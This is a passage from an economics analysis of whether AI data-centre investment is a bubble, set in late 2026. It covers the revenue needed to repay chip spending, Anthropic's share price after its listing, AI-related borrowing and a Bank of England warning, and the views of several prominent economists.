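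Wachter and Wachter accept that this could happen. Managers may be too optimistic about AI, as they were about fibre-optic cable. Each company may also be building enough to win a market that only one or two can win. When the researchers repeated the calculation for each company, the factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the five don't seem to share one belief. Managers could also be too cautious, in which case the true gain would be larger than their spending implies.

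The method can't show where the managers' beliefs came from. If they raised their forecasts because customers were buying more AI, and some of those customers had overestimated its benefits, the 2.7 figure already includes that error.

### How much revenue the data centres need

A more direct approach is to calculate how much the data centres must earn. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, estimate that six companies, the five above and SpaceX, have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. They expect the six to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030. The companies would need $13.1 trillion of AI revenue over ten years to break even, and $18.7 trillion to earn the same return as they do from their existing businesses. Even the lower figure is roughly equal to their total revenue over the past ten years.

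The revenue has to exceed the investment by so much because it must also pay for electricity, staff and taxes, and give investors a return. It also has to come quickly, because chips soon become outdated. If a company invests an amount I in chips that last n years, and investors require a yearly return r, the chips must bring in

A = I × r/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

every year after running costs. The next table applies this to $100 billion of chips.

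| Life of the chips | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $54 billion | $58 billion | $62 billion |
| 4 years | $28 billion | $32 billion | $35 billion |
| 6 years | $20 billion | $23 billion | $26 billion |

To earn a 10 percent return, chips that last two years have to bring in two and a half times as much each year as chips that last six. Experts' estimates of chip life cover almost this whole range. Bernstein and Cummings report that technology companies generally expect five to six years, Wachter and Wachter use four, and Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, warns that chips could become obsolete in two or three. A working chip becomes obsolete when newer ones do the same job so much more cheaply that nobody will rent the old one at a profitable price. That probably won't happen while computing power is scarce, and in the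 third quarter Anthropic was still paying high prices to rent it at short notice. But if companies build too much capacity, the oldest chips will probably stand idle first.

Chips and other computing equipment make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. The building and its power supply make up the rest and should last much longer, so the assumed chip life affects the total less than it does in the table.

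The return investors require matters more if the revenue comes late. A payment of $1 trillion in ten years is worth $614 billion today to investors who require 5 percent a year, but only $247 billion to those who require 15 percent. Bernstein and Cummings think delay is the main danger. In 1900 only 5 percent of mechanical power in the United States was electric, and it took about another 30 years to reach 80 percent. If demand for AI grew that slowly, the chips now in data centres would be obsolete before the customers arrived.

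Other analysts have reached similar totals. Callum Williams of The Economist compared several estimates. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that these estimates cluster between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion a year by 2030, five to six times what the companies now earn from AI. That equals 8 to 10 percent of American GDP in 2026, though the customers would be worldwide. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because analysts who start from similar spending forecasts tend to get similar answers.

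The "five to six times" figure is also doubtful, because it implies that AI revenue is now about $500 billion a year. But in September, Bernstein and Cummings wrote that the six companies would need $520 billion to $850 billion in the next year, or three to four and a half times this year's AI revenue, which puts this year's at about $180 billion. The higher estimate probably counts more companies or more kinds of sales. Revenue would have to grow by at least 50 percent a year until 2030 if it starts at $500 billion, or nearly double every year if it starts at $180 billion.

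The consulting firm Bain has published a much higher estimate. *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) reports Bain's estimate that AI companies will need $6 trillion a year in revenue by 2031, when existing markets for AI might bring in at most $1.8 trillion. A year earlier, Bain said they would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and would probably fall $800 billion short (Bloomberg, *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says*, 2025). For the newer estimate, Bain expects companies to spend $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2031 and assumes that this will be a quarter of their revenue. If it were half, they would need only $3 trillion. Fast-growing companies often invest a large share of their revenue, so the $6 trillion estimate deserves less weight than the others.

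None of these figures is a forecast of what AI will earn. They can also change, because companies that see revenue falling behind can cancel data centres they haven't started, though they can't recover what they have already spent.

### Share prices in early December 2026

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it went public on 19 November, and the price closed 17 percent higher that day. It then fell 12 percent in one day, while the Nasdaq index fell 3.7 percent, according to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026). Within a week the shares were trading below $83. By 4 December, according to Forlini, they were about 45 percent above that price, which values the company at roughly $2.2 trillion. Swings of hundreds of billions of dollars within days, with little news about the company's long-term earnings, suggest that investors are very unsure what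 it is worth.

If investors buy Anthropic shares at a $2.2 trillion valuation and want to earn 10 percent a year without dividends, the company has to be worth about $5.7 trillion in ten years. If its shares then sell for 25 times yearly profit, that profit has to be about $230 billion. The revenue needed to earn it depends on the profit margin, the share of revenue left after all costs.

| Profit margin in ten years | Revenue needed | Multiple of current revenue | Growth per year |
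|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.9 trillion | 13 | 30% |
| 10% | $2.3 trillion | 34 | 42% |

Current revenue here is the third quarter's $17 billion multiplied by four. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so a 13-fold rise over ten years is not absurd. But rivals could force it to cut prices, which would leave its margin closer to 10 percent even if customers found its models extremely useful.

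Prices in the wider market also assume fast growth. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 were paying dividends worth 1.06 percent of their share prices. The earlier formula P = D/(r − g) can be rearranged as

g = r − D/P

Wachter and Wachter estimate that investors require a return of about 8 percent after inflation, so dividends have to grow by about 7 percent a year forever. Companies can achieve some of the growth in dividends per share by buying back their own shares, which leaves fewer shares to pay dividends on. Investors may also accept a lower return, but even at 6 percent, dividends would need to grow by about 5 percent a year, which is still fast for the economy as a whole.

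Technology shares had fallen before Anthropic's debut. During the autumn the S&P 500 dropped by 10 percent, and the Nasdaq-100 was briefly down by 20 percent. Roubini (2026), in *The AI boom is not a bubble*, attributes the fall partly to the brief removal of Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Landymore reports that Google's parent company lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after its search advertising grew more slowly than investors expected. People's use of Google's AI search features contributed to the loss, because it drew them away from ordinary search results and the company was struggling to make money from the features.

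Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, points out that chip makers' shares are now cheaper relative to their earnings than the market as a whole, unlike in 1999 and 2000. He calls the market a self-correcting bubble because worry about high prices keeps them from rising too far, according to 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026). But chip makers' earnings come from the building boom. The economist Torsten Slok told Fortune (2026) that the most profitable part of the AI business depends on the least profitable part continuing to increase its revenue or raise money. If AI companies stop buying chips, chip makers' earnings will fall, and their shares will turn out to have been expensive at today's prices.

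### Borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the capital spending of the five largest will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026, so they have to borrow more or find others to build for them.

For example, a developer might build a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from lenders, and rent it to a technology company. The technology company gets the computing power without borrowing the $8 billion itself. If weak demand for AI leaves the data centre worth only $6 billion when the lease ends, the owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose up to $2 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements put more debt on each data centre and make it harder to see who would bear the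 losses.

In November the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. That is more than twice last year's amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, Morningstar reports. Counting debts, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, the companies' total potential exposure is just over $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). Most of this exposure consists of bills that the companies may well be able to pay, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

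The Bank of England is concerned that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place could spread to others. 信報's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* reports that the Bank also said shares still looked expensive on some measures after their recent fall, and that their value depended heavily on AI earning the profits investors expect. The warning would apply even if every customer had judged AI correctly, because a borrower can fail if a useful technology earns money too late to repay its loans.

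### What economists disagree about

Prominent commentators have reached different conclusions from much the same data, largely because they are worried about different things.

| Name | Is AI a bubble? | What the argument mainly turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Servaas Storm | Yes | How useful AI is |
| Gary Gensler | Yes | Debt |
| Jared Bernstein | Probably | Whether companies profit in time, and debt |
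| Paul Krugman | Uncertain | Who captures the profit |
| Jason Furman | Uncertain | Who captures the profit |
| Nouriel Roubini | No | How useful AI is |

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, comes closest to the critics' original claim. In December 2025, Storm argued that customers wouldn't pay enough for the "rather modest services" of language models, which would never work properly however many chips companies added. Storm thought specialised AI, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, would be worth the money. Developments over the past year have weakened this argument. Models have solved famous mathematical problems, the best automation rate on freelance projects has risen sixfold, and customers have paid Anthropic far more than before.

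Some of Storm's other reasons are stronger. Cheap Chinese models could push prices down, and if chips become obsolete in two or three years, companies will still owe money they borrowed to buy them. Storm also expects shortages of workers, materials and grid connections to increase the build time for a large data centre from about two years to seven or more. Such delays would hurt companies that have promised rapid growth, but they would also limit the oversupply Storm predicts, which would help owners of data centres that are already running.

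Roubini, who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the risk of an unsustainable bubble has been exaggerated. In a September interview, he called AI a real global investment boom, supported by technology companies' spending and the productivity gains they expect from AI (卜, *“末日博士”鲁比尼：AI并非泡沫，真正危险的是这四件事*). He still expected some falls in share prices. The spending is weak support for his view because the dispute is about whether that spending makes sense, so his argument depends on productivity gains that national statistics don't yet clearly show.

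Krugman told Bernstein and Furman in November that he was surprisingly uncertain about AI companies' valuations. He finds them hard to understand because the big spenders in the internet boom captured little of the gain, even though the technology mattered enormously. But he said that people who know the technology better, such as Azhar, have reasons to think the valuations make sense. Krugman also sees none of the popular mania of earlier bubbles, when bars showed financial news instead of sports. Established companies are doing most of the investing this time, but that is only mildly reassuring, because experienced managers also built too much fibre-optic capacity during the internet boom.

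Furman's case for a bubble is that nothing keeps customers loyal. Google could win about 90 percent of the search market, but people can easily switch between Claude and ChatGPT. As models improve, older and cheaper ones also become good enough for most purposes, just as most drivers don't need a racing car. He hesitates to call it a bubble because his warning about Tesla was mistaken and because AI companies have a small chance of enormous profits. A 5 percent chance that Anthropic is worth $44 trillion would justify its current $2.2 trillion valuation. But this reasoning can justify almost any price, since nobody can measure that probability.

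Mark Zandi of Moody's also worries about who profits. He notes that investors were right about the internet's economic potential 25 years ago, but many still lost a lot of money (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*).

Bernstein worries mostly about timing. His co-author Ryan Cummings expects trillions of dollars of profits eventually, but not soon enough to justify the investment. They also point to the AI developers' losses. In 2025 Anthropic lost about $1.76 for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI about $1.60, more than double Uber's rate in 2016. Anthropic's losses are now weaker evidence, because the company roughly broke even over the second and third quarters of 2026. Bernstein has become more worried about debt, which was not yet financing much of the boom when he and Cummings first called it a bubble in October 2025.

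Gary Gensler, who headed the US Securities and Exchange Commission under President Biden, told CNN that AI is "already a bubble" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*). He compared it to electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. In all three cases, investors paid for the infrastructure before the revenue arrived. Gensler's main concern is debt, and he thinks lenders have lent too much, too fast. He expects the largest technology companies to survive, but thinks some of the heavily indebted firms that rent computing power to AI developers could go bankrupt. He thinks the resulting recession would begin before the November 2028 presidential election and be milder than the one that followed the 2008 crisis.

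Gensler, quoted in *Newsmax National Report and Bloomberg The Close* (Power and Consequences, 2026), also says that Anthropic doesn't have the cash flows yet. Its operations bring in more cash than they use, but it has promised to spend far more than it currently earns. Many of the companies building data centres have borrowed on the assumption that AI developers can keep such promises.
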